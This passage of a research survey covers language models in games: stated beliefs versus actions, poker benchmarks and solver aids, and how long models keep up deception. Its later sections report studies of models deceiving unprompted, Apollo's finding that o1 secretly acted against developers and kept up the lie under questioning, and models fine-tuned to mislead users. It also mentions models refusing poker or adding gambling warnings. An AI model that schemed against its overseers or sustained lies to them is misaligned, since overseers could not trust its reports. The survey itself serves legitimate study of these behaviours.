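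Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" to mean an accurate estimate that a linear probe can read when the model chooses an action, whether or not the model uses that estimate. They argue that this distinction hardly matters for their claim, because a model that has the estimate and still chooses badly has failed to turn available information into a good action. That is a fair description of the failure, but it doesn't show that the estimate guides the model's play, which an experimenter needs to know to predict the next move.

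### Comparing actions with stated beliefs

Comparing a model's actions with its stated beliefs avoids having to interpret its activations. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) made this comparison for three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. At each decision, the model chose an action, then gave probabilities for the hidden facts in response to a separate request that didn't mention the action.

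The stated beliefs differed by 0.25 to 0.29 on average from the correct beliefs against an equilibrium opponent. This difference is the amount of probability that would have to be moved to make the two match. For comparison, a Kuhn poker player with the queen would be off by 0.25 if they ignored an equilibrium opponent's bet and still thought the opponent had a one-half chance of holding the jack.

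The models' actions fitted even these beliefs poorly. On average, the models gave a probability of 39% to 53% to best responses to their own stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. In some match-ups, a model took the same action regardless of its observations. Where actions varied, the Qwen and Mistral models beat chance by 19 and 17 percentage points, respectively, and the OLMo model fell slightly below chance.

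These small models therefore appear to fail both at forming beliefs and at acting on them. Kingston and colleagues caution that the two requests described the opponent differently, so a model may have acted on a belief it never stated. A mismatch is evidence that the two answers are inconsistent, but the cause could lie in either step.

### What changes with written reasoning

In their appendix, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that rely on stated beliefs, this time with three closed models. GPT-5.4 mini answered without written reasoning, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write out their reasoning first.

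| Test | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of stated beliefs | Similar to the best open model or slightly better | Much better in almost all tests |
| Effect of separate strategies for blue and red rounds | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Consistency with Bayes' rule over time | Declines | Declines more slowly |
| Preference for a letter | Favours B | Mostly gone |

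These two reasoning models therefore don't share the letter bias or the difficulty with combining inferences, although they still show some of the drift. It is less clear whether reasoning models act on their beliefs, because Sobotka and colleagues reported the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini. Playing the best response to its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in 8.5% of the simplest games, which had two actions, and 28.1% of games with three. It wasn't possible to test whether any closed model's activations held better beliefs than its answers.

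The maze study offers a more direct comparison because it measured gpt-oss 20B, which Sobotka and colleagues also tested, before and after it reasoned. Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best move given its decoded belief. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the probe's accuracy in locating the model in the maze fell from 35% to 13%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the values came from a model of its preferences that predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The task also had no opponent, and the prompt showed the whole maze.

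*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports a closer link between belief and action when the model had to infer its opponent's strategy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed opponents. After each sentence of the model's chain of thought, the researchers measured its belief about which opponent it faced and which action it favoured. Changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. The belief settled 40% of the way through the reasoning against opponents that always cooperated and 29% of the way through against those that always defected, while the action settled only near the end.

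Here the more serious errors came from wrong beliefs. One opponent, called tit-for-tat, copied the model's previous move, so the best response was to cooperate. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's final identification of this opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid because the model was shown only the last ten rounds, and once both players had defected throughout them, tit-for-tat looked exactly like an opponent that always defects. The model could also favor the best action while holding a wrong belief. Against an opponent that moved at random, it identified the opponent correctly only 26% of the time but gave the best action a probability of 87%, because defecting is also the best response to most of the other possible opponents.

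Newer models can still diagnose a situation correctly and respond badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier, and explain each order in writing. They named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same observations. Two of the four models did worse than the simple rule.

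These two models ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, and Deb and Krishnan attribute their low scores to paying too much for protection. The task has no opponent, and a good order depends on costs several weeks ahead, so part of the shortfall may come from limited lookahead. The reference program also had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models received only a description. A model that correctly identifies a failing supplier still has to work out how long the disruption will last and how much extra stock is worth buying.

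## How well do the best models play poker, and what improves their play?

Kuhn poker and four-in-a-row each isolate a few abilities, while full-scale poker requires all of them in the same hand. In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five shared cards, dealt in three stages: three on the flop, one on the turn and one on the river. Players bet before the flop and after each stage. In the no-limit version, they can bet any amount up to all their chips. Two compulsory bets, the small blind and the big blind, start the pot, and researchers often report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). Strong professionals win about 50 mbb/hand, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

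### Playing against a near-equilibrium program

Provost and colleagues had 13 language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium by calculating its strategy during play. Each model played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received a text description of the hand so far and had no calculators or other tools.

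All four researchers work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker players access to the program, so they have a commercial interest in showing its strength. Outsiders can't inspect the program to check how close it comes to equilibrium. The main evidence for its strength is a 150,000-hand match in 2022, in which it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 194 ± 41 mbb/hand.

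Luck makes such matches hard to interpret, because a single hand can swing by hundreds of big blinds while differences in skill amount to a fraction of a big blind per hand. The benchmark therefore uses AIVAT, which removes much of the luck from each result. It subtracts the change in a player's expected winnings after each random event from what the player actually won. Random events include the deal and any choice that the opponent program makes with known probabilities.

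For example, suppose both players in Kuhn poker follow equilibrium strategies, and the first player receives the king, bets, and wins two chips when her opponent calls with the queen. Her expected result was −1/18 of a chip before the deal, 7/6 once she had the king, 4/3 once he had the queen, and 2 once he called. The changes between these values add up to 37/18. Subtracting that total from the two chips she won leaves −1/18, her strategy's expected result per hand.

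AIVAT doesn't correct for the tested player's own choices, so her mistakes still count in full. If she checked the king and then folded to a bluff, her adjusted result would be three chips lower than if she had called. In hold'em, the expected values are only estimates, so some luck remains. But the corrections average zero over many hands, so poor estimates add noise without favouring either player. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, which gives the same precision with about a tenth of the hands.

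| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
| Program that folds whenever it can | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Program that acts at random | −2,849 ± 300 |

The losses of OpenAI's models fell from 1,362 to 160 in less than three years. Grok 4, however, did about as well as a program that folds every hand. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports losses of 132 ± 25 for GPT-5.5 and 170 ± 28 for Claude Opus 4.7 against the same opponent, in tests from April and May 2026. Neither study covers models released since June 2026.

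The best models lost about as much to GTO Wizard AI as Slumbot did, but this doesn't show that they play as well as Slumbot. The Slumbot match took place four years earlier, and its result is in raw chips, without AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. Also, players who lose equally to an equilibrium opponent can differ greatly in how much they could lose to an opponent who adapts to them.

Provost and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model loses nothing by bluffing too rarely, for example. Because the players alternate seats, equilibrium play would break even, and a model's exploitability (what a best-responding opponent would win from it) must be at least as large as its loss to GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.3's exploitability is therefore roughly 160 mbb/hand or more.

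When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold most hands to every re-raise. Provost and colleagues think models play this way because they evaluate each hand by itself, without considering the other hands they could hold in the same situation. A poker search that covers only the player's actual cards has the same flaw.

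The models also misread cards they can see. GPT-5.3 mistook the suits in about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as matching, and the error usually persisted to the end of the hand. Li and colleagues describe a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and no pair. Such errors lose chips, but they are not failures of planning or of inference about hidden facts.

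Refusals and formatting errors can distort scores. The prompt in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) described poker as a closed research simulation so that models wouldn't refuse to play or add warnings about gambling. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a model that gives an invalid answer gets one retry and folds automatically if that is also invalid, so a formatting error can count as a decision to fold.

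### What tournaments between models add

Unlike matches against an opponent that never adapts, tournaments between models can show whether a model exploits other players' mistakes. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform where AI models compete. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a two-player no-limit event for the top eight models on the platform's poker leaderboard. Success is supposed to depend on inferring the opponent's cards and adapting to its style.

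A poker tournament shows only which entrant did best against the others, and different tournaments have had different winners. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine models, most of which struggled with bluffing, position and basic maths. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and GPT-5.2 had the highest rating.

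A large win may mainly reflect weak opposition. In *LLM Poker Arena*, a small project on a personal website, GPT-5 won 1,433 mbb/hand in two-player matches against other models. A player who folds every hand in such a match loses at most 750 mbb/hand, the average of the two blinds, so GPT-5's opponents lost almost twice as much on average as they would have by always folding.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) ran 50 seven-player tournaments of 20 hands each. Four of its models also appear in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, which ranks them in a different order.

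| Model | Chips won in Poker Arena | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | −204 ± 86 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | −600 ± 151 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | −178 ± 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | −308 ± 45 |

Grok 4 finished second in the tournaments despite its very poor result against the near-equilibrium program, possibly because its aggressive style works well against models that give up too easily. Kimi K2 alone lost 12,558 chips, nearly two-thirds of what Claude and Grok won together. But the formats also differ in number of players and stack size, and luck has a large effect over Poker Arena's 1,000 hands. Only Claude's gain and Kimi's loss were clearly different from zero.

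Singla and colleagues also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine measures: bet sizing, bluffing, reading opponents, composure after bad luck, adaptability, predictions, mixing of actions, factual accuracy and awareness of position (who acts first). Grok had the highest average, at 0.61. Claude won the most chips but came fifth, at 0.58. The researchers conclude that ranking models by chips alone misrepresents what they can do.

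The profile can suggest where a player goes wrong. Kimi scored only 0.36 for bet sizing and 0.26 for position, which may explain its losses. But some scores are weak measures of skill. Grok's bluffing score, the highest at 0.83, came from six bluffs, four of which made everyone else fold. Singla and colleagues consider fewer than 20 bluffs too few for full confidence. The success rate also depends on the opponents, since all six bluffs would have failed against players who never fold.

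The score for mixing has a different problem, which is that it measures how varied a model's actions are in a given position and betting round without accounting for its cards. A second player in Kuhn poker who always bets a king and always checks a queen or jack would appear to mix his actions, even though he never bluffs and his bets always reveal that he has the king.

### Rules chosen by software

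Li and colleagues suspected that models fail to use some of their poker knowledge. A model may be able to explain bluffing and betting odds correctly but apply the wrong principle in a particular hand. Their program, PokerSkill, therefore analyses the situation before the model acts and gives the model only the relevant advice.

Experienced poker players on the team wrote the rules. The software sorts the model's cards into one of 23 classes, recognises about 60 patterns of earlier betting, and assigns each hand an attack budget and a defence budget. The attack budget is a rough measure of how much betting a hand can support:

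remaining budget = starting budget − sum of the weights of earlier bets,

where a larger bet relative to the pot has a greater weight. The defence budget similarly limits how many bets the hand should call. The software uses these numbers to draw up a short list of reasonable actions, and the model chooses one.

One of GPT-5.5's hands shows what this leaves for the model to decide. The model held the five and four of clubs, and after a raise and a re-raise before the flop, the pot was 18 big blinds. The flop was a seven, a six and a jack. The software described the hand to the model as a strong draw, since any three or eight would complete a straight, and set its attack budget at 5. It then listed a single option, a bet of a quarter of the pot. The model bet 5 big blinds, and its opponent called.

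The turn was another six. The remaining budget of about 4.5 allowed more betting, but checking was the only action listed. The model checked, and so did its opponent. The river was a nine, which left the model with only the pair of sixes on the table. The list now offered a large bluff, a small bet or a check. The model bet 21 big blinds into a pot of 28. Its stated reasons were that it would almost always lose if it checked and that the opponent's earlier check made many strong hands unlikely.

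A bluff of this size makes a profit if the opponent folds more than 21/49, or 43%, of the time. Whether it belongs to a sound strategy depends on what the model would do with its other hands. The prompt's formula for the share of bets that should be bluffs was the bet divided by the sum of the pot and the bet, which also gives 43%. That is too high, because the opponent pays 21 to win 49, and the calculation used for Kuhn poker then gives a share of 21/70, or 30%. The prompt's formula gives the number of bluffs per strong hand instead. Even with the correct figure, a model that decides one hand at a time would need a way to bluff in the right proportion of hands.

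Li and colleagues also tested the rules without a language model by running a program that always took the first action on the list.

| Player | Without rules (mbb/hand) | With rules (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules with no language model | n/a | −132 ± 19 |

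The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the combination lost less than half as much as either, so the model evidently helps when the software leaves it a choice. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the rules-only program always takes the first option on a list that the software doesn't rank, which is a crude way to use the list. In the hand above, the large bluff came first on the river list, so the rules-only program would presumably have bluffed too. After the flop, the model may have contributed only the exact size of its bets.

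The size of the improvement is also uncertain for the two Claude models. If the ± figures are standard errors, as the main results table in *PokerSkill* states, Opus 4.7's improvement of 83 has a standard error of about 70. For Opus 4.6 without rules, Li and colleagues quote an uncertainty of 44, about half of the 86 that Provost and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting, whereas the earlier benchmark doesn't specify a reasoning setting, so the rules may not be the only difference between the two results.

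Li and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that models have trouble choosing which principle to apply. This resembles the failure to act on an accurate belief, but the experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. PokerSkill also identifies the model's hand, which reduces the harm from misread cards, and rejects illegal actions. Testing a version that described the cards and betting accurately but gave no strategic advice would show how much these corrections matter.

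Some planning errors remained. A model would sometimes bet on the flop and turn, then face a raise on the river that its hand was too weak to call. Each bet was within the budget, but the budget only tracks earlier bets, and neither the software nor the model had planned for the raise.

### Training and access to a solver

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, examined models' written reasoning to find the causes of their poor play. They used two-player Leduc hold'em and two-player limit Texas hold'em. The models were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters.

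The models made three kinds of error. They relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating. They also got facts wrong. GPT-4o, for example, called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although that hand wins about 60% of the time. Finally, some models acted against their own conclusions, as when Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three and then raised.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In both games, o4-mini, the strongest model tested, scored higher for acting on its reasoning (1.85 and 1.88) than for factual accuracy (1.56 and 1.65). It seems to have had more trouble getting the facts right than following its own conclusions. The sample is small, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences its choice.

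Lin and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen2.5-7B by training it. They first had it imitate about 5,000 examples of expert play, in which a solver (a program that calculates equilibrium strategies) chose the actions and a language model wrote the explanations. One version then played against itself and learned only from the final result of each game. Another received a score from the solver for every action. A third approach let the model consult a solver during the game. The table shows how each version did against a program that plays close to equilibrium.

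| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Kuhn poker (chips in 100 games) | Leduc hold'em (chips in 100 games) |
|---|---|---|
| No poker training | −36 | −68.5 |
| Imitation, then self-play | −14 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then a score for every action | −2 | −34 |
| Trained to consult a solver during play | not tested | −3 |

Self-play seems to have helped in Kuhn poker and hurt in Leduc hold'em. A likely reason is that a hand of Kuhn poker has at most three actions, so the result gives a good deal of information about each one. In a longer game, a model may make four good decisions and lose because of the fifth, and the final result doesn't show which one was wrong. Scoring every action avoids this problem, but the solver has to provide the scores. With only 100 games per match, differences of a few chips are weak evidence.

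Training improved the reasoning in the model's explanations more than their factual accuracy. In Leduc hold'em, imitation training followed by training on action scores raised the model's rating for game-theoretic reasoning from 0.95 to 1.93, close to the maximum of 2, while factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The model learned to write like a professional but still couldn't reliably calculate hand strengths. This limit may not be permanent, since the model was trained on only 5,000 examples. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that mastering even Leduc hold'em takes at least 400,000 examples of expert actions.

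### Memory and reasoning effort

Players who remember past hands can learn how their opponents play. To test this, Singla and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 notes from an earlier tournament and compared their results with those from sessions started without notes. Each comparison used ten pairs of ten-hand sessions.

| Model | Chips per session with notes | Chips per session without notes | *p*-value |
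|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | 0.10 |

Singla and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 used the notes well, while Kimi relied too much on outdated information. None of the differences is statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* < 0.05), so chance could explain all three. The notes may also have been less useful because opponents kept the same aliases only within a session, so a name in the notes might have referred to a different player in the next one. A better test of learning from experience would keep the same opponents under the same names.

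More reasoning per decision might also help, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.3 lost 160 mbb/hand with extra-high reasoning and 182 with high reasoning, a difference much smaller than its uncertainty of about 49. The extra-high setting cost $1,041, compared with $288 for high. Both settings allow a lot of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with very little. GPT-5.4 Mini lost 1,079 mbb/hand without reasoning, but its smaller size may explain much of that loss.

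Li and colleagues speculate that deeper reasoning could make play worse, because a model that considers more factors has more chances to choose the wrong one. They point out that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost more than GPT-5.3. However, the differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison is between different models rather than one model at different reasoning settings.

### Whose ability do these results measure?

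PokerSkill does part of the planning for the model by limiting its options, and a solver can do nearly all of it. When Qwen2.5-7B followed a solver's advice, it lost only 3 chips in 100 games to a near-equilibrium program, close to the solver's own average result of breaking even. Lin and colleagues attribute the small loss to occasional mistakes in using the tool. The result shows that the model learned to consult a solver and follow its advice, but not that its own planning improved.

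PokerSkill's improvement is harder to attribute because both the rules and the model contribute. Having the software choose at random from its list of options would show more fairly what the rules achieve alone. It would also help to give the same rules to a much weaker language model. If that model did almost as well as GPT-5.5, most of the improvement would come from the rules.

A model can also plan before the game starts. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues), models write poker programs that compete at six-player tables, and each model gets five rounds to improve its program. Claude 4 Sonnet's program finished first, though this again only ranks it within one group. Writing a program removes some difficulties of playing directly. Ordinary code doesn't misread a suit, and it can draw a random number to bluff with a jack with a probability of exactly one third, whereas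 language models tend to repeat the same action.

The relevant measurement depends on what one wants to predict. A test without tools measures what the model can work out during play, but it may greatly underestimate how well a system can play when it can run code or consult a solver. PokerSkill depends on rules that human experts wrote, and Lin and colleagues supplied a solver and trained their model to use it. In an unfamiliar game for which nobody had prepared such help, a model could still get around some of its limits by writing its own program, if it understood the rules and had time to test the code.

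## How long do models keep up a deception?

A bluff in poker only has to work until the opponent folds or calls. A player who hides their role in a party game may have to defend a false claim about it through a whole discussion. A consultant who misreports a project's progress may have to base the next report on the false one. Success at bluffing in poker is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep a false account consistent under questioning or carry out a strategy of deception across many tasks.

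Experiments also differ in why the model deceives. Some researchers instruct or train it to deceive. In many games the rules reward deception without anyone asking for it. In other experiments nobody mentions deception, but the model does worse if it is honest. Deceiving on instruction shows that a model can deceive, while deceiving unprompted also shows that it tends to.

### One false message

*Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested for single bluffs with a version of matching pennies. The model secretly chose A or B and sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. The prompt told the model to earn as many points as possible and didn't mention deception, so the payoffs were its only incentive to deceive. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the option the model hadn't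 chosen. They ran each condition 144 times with eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows how often the five most deceptive models misreported their choice.

| Model | Single game | Single game, opponent has already chosen | First of three games | Third of three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 30% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 9% | 19% | 4% |
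| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 3% | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

All five models deceived less when the opponent had already chosen and a lie could no longer change anything, so their lies were not just random mismatches between message and choice. But deceiving more often isn't always better play, because an opponent who expects a lie every time can assume the opposite of each message. A message reveals nothing about the choice only if true and false claims are equally common.

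The rate of deception changed with the wording of the prompt, so the low rates are not evidence that the models couldn't bluff. In a prisoner's dilemma, renaming the options from A and B to "cooperate" and "defect" raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate from 27% to 63% and Claude 3 Opus's from 30% to 71%. In matching pennies, a reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced GPT-4 Turbo's rate from 16% to zero. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the choice made Llama 3 70B deceive more often (61%) and Claude 3 Opus less often (14%).

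In the three-game version, deception rates fell in the last game, although Taylor and Bergen had expected them to rise because a player no longer has a reputation to protect. One possible reason is that each game ended by revealing both choices, so an opponent who had been lied to would have less reason to believe the next message. The models may also have written vaguer messages, which the measure doesn't count as deceptive. Neither explanation implies that the models had lost the ability to deceive.

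### Hiding a role

In hidden-role games, a deception has to last for at least one discussion. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a text version of the game of the same name, with five crewmates and two impostors. The crewmates do tasks around a map while the impostors kill crewmates and pretend to do tasks. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to expel. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or expelling both impostors. The impostors win if they outnumber the crewmates or the game reaches 50 steps. The prompt contained only the rules, with no suggestions on how to deceive.

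Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models available in April 2025 and gave each model two Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. The "deception" rating depends on results as an impostor and the "detection" rating on results as a crewmate. An impostor with rating *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, facing crewmates with an average rating of *R*<sub>*c*</sub>, has an expected chance of winning of

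*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>*c*</sub> − *R*<sub>*i*</sub>)/400</sup>).

An impostor with a 100-point rating lead has a 64% chance of winning. After each game, its rating changes by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and this chance, so it gains more from a win that was less likely.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were similar to those of smaller models and models without reasoning training. The ratings measure who wins, not how long a false account survives. An impostor can win without defending a story in detail, either by killing quickly or because the crewmates are too slow to finish before step 50.

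Impostors can also deceive without lying outright. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define deception to include true statements that mislead, such as an accurate but irrelevant point that diverts the discussion. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found equivocation to be language models' main form of deception in Among Us, more common than outright lies. An evasive player has less to keep consistent, because saying only that the evidence is unclear makes no claim that a later answer could contradict. Anyone who was in a particular room can contradict an impostor who falsely claims to have been there.

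### Games that end too soon

*MindGames*, a competition held with the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, included a similar game called Secret Mafia. Two of the six players are mafia, one is a doctor, one is a detective and two are ordinary villagers. Each night the mafia choose someone to kill, and each day everyone talks and votes to expel a suspect. The villagers win by expelling both mafia members, and the mafia win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. As in Among Us, the rules reward deception but do not require it.

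The competition's final ranking for this game is poor evidence of skill at deception. The competition report, *MindGames* (2026), found at least one invalid action, such as trying to protect a player who was already dead, in 50.3% of the 882 final-stage games. The top-ranked entry among small models made such errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made them in 129, and 61 of those games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a normal game lasts 8 to 12. The organisers conclude that the ranking mostly reflects which entries survived other players' errors.

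Even a complete game may not require a long deception. The first killing leaves two mafia members and three others. If the players then vote out one of those three, the numbers are equal and the mafia win after only one discussion.

Some deceptions failed because of the scaffold, the software around the model. Mafia players sometimes revealed their partner when their private reasoning ended up in a public message. Several teams fixed this without further training by having the scaffold publish only a marked part of the model's output.

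Extra memory did not reliably help. When one team added a component for remembering and analysing earlier events, the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model, the same design won 45% of games. The model may not have been able to use its notes before that training, so a poor result with a memory tool doesn't show how long the model could keep its deception consistent.

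### Werewolf

In Werewolf, a game closely related to Mafia, villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking on the Game Arena platform in January 2026. Kelly describes the models comparing players' claims with their votes and using inconsistencies to persuade their teammates. A werewolf therefore has to keep both its words and its votes consistent with its false role. But each model has a single rating that covers play on both sides, so the ranking doesn't show whether a model is good at deceiving others or at detecting deception.

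A smaller benchmark comes closer to measuring how long models keep up a deception. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes games with two werewolves and four villagers, including a seer who can secretly check other players. Each pair of models played ten games in each role. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games and that its manipulation rate as a werewolf was 93% on both the first and second days, a level no other model maintained.

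The steady rate suggests that GPT-5's false accounts held up as other players gained more information to check them against. But two days is a short time, and the second-day figure can only include games that lasted that long. Foaster also chose models that already played Werewolf reasonably well and used a simple version of the game to save money. The result doesn't show whether the deception would hold up in a longer game or against stronger opponents.

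### Are models better at deceiving than at detecting?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their ratings that progress at the frontier has improved deception more than detection. But the detection rating is a weaker measure of individual skill. A crewmate who is excellent at detection can lose because the other four crewmates vote badly, whereas an impostor has only one partner. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. So even if models differed equally in both skills, the differences would tend to show up less clearly in the crewmates' results.

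They also ran 400 games between two models. The larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, did better as an impostor, and the smaller one, Phi-4, did better as a crewmate. This fits their conclusion, but comparing two models from different developers can't show that size was the cause. *Lies We Can See* reports that O'Gara (2023) had earlier found stronger models to be more effective deceivers in a game called Hoodwinked, mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion. Their actions differed little from those of weaker models.

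In Secret Mafia, the mafia won more often than other roles. A calculation with random votes shows that much of this advantage comes from the rules. The calculation assumes that the mafia kill a villager every night and the doctor never saves anyone.

1. On the first day, two of the five surviving players are mafia. The vote expels a villager with probability 3/5, and the mafia win.
2. With probability 2/5, the vote expels a mafia member instead. The other one kills again that night, which leaves one mafia member and two villagers.
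3. On the second day, the vote finds the last mafia member with probability 1/3, and the villagers win.

The villagers therefore win 2/5 × 1/3, or about 13%, of games, and the mafia win 87% without deceiving anyone. One team in the competition reported results close to those of random voting: its system won 88% to 96% of games as mafia and, at first, 16% as a villager. The comparison is rough because the real game also has a detective and a doctor who can help the villagers, but a high win rate for the mafia isn't enough to demonstrate skilled deception.

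The same team later raised its villagers' win rate to 60%, while its results as mafia stayed in the same range. Another reported a ninefold improvement for villagers and a 2.5-fold improvement for mafia. Part of the difference is that a side winning 90% of its games has little room to improve. The villagers also have the harder inference to make, because the mafia know everyone's side from the start. (In The Chameleon, the party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word, the deceiver is the one who lacks information.)

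Several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as the mafia. The teams attribute this to training in which human ratings reward truthful answers. If so, a model may avoid lying even though it could sustain a false account, and its results as mafia would underestimate its ability to keep up a deception. A reluctant model could still have a high win rate, because the mafia can often win without saying anything false.

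### Repeated questions

Researchers have also questioned models after a deception. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave models a goal and placed them in an environment where secretly acting against their developers or users would help them achieve it. The researchers then asked follow-up questions about what the models had done. Once OpenAI's o1 had acted deceptively, it maintained the deception in more than 85% of its answers. Nobody instructed the model to lie, although in some tests the prompt told it to pursue its goal at all costs. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since o1 is almost two years old.

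The average share of answers that maintain a deception doesn't show how long deceptions last. If each answer independently had an 85% chance of maintaining the deception, about half of deceptions would last four questions and 20% would last ten. If the model instead kept up the deception throughout 85% of runs and confessed at the first question in the rest, the average would be the same, but 85% of deceptions would last ten questions. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record the question at which each deception ended.

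In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (February 2025), Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues trained models to mislead users on certain topics, then checked whether they remained deceptive over a longer conversation. Some stopped after the first answer. They may have learned to give only one false answer, so this doesn't show that they were unable to keep up a false account. Training on separate questions and answers could produce that pattern, since a model would see no examples of defending a falsehood.

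These two results are hard to compare. In Apollo's tests, the deception served a goal in the prompt, so the model still had a reason to deceive when asked the second question. A model that has learned to give false answers about a topic may have no such goal, so a true second answer does not necessarily mean it failed at something it was trying to do.

### Deception over a series of tasks

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows models through a simulated consulting project for a start-up. One model, the performer, works through 14 tasks, from analysing user research to writing a launch plan, and later tasks build on earlier ones. It has up to three attempts at each task. Another model, GPT-5-mini, plays the supervisor. After each attempt, the supervisor writes feedback and updates scores from −1 to 1 for its trust in the performer, its satisfaction with the work and its comfort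 with the relationship.

Before each task, there is a 50% chance of an event that makes honest work harder. Part of a survey may be missing, for example, or investors may threaten to withdraw $500,000 unless they get a report within two weeks. Every event has four versions, ranging from low to critical pressure. The prompts generally don't ask for deception, but some events come close. In one, the chief executive orders the consultants to exaggerate what they can deliver.

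When the project is over, GPT-5 audits the entire record and decides whether each attempt was deceptive, what form the deception took, and how serious it was on a scale from 0 to 4. Xu and colleagues ran 11 models through 20 projects each, with the same sequences of events for every model. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Attempts judged deceptive | Supervisor's average trust |
|---|---|---|
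| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | +0.46 |
| o3 | 41% | +0.30 |
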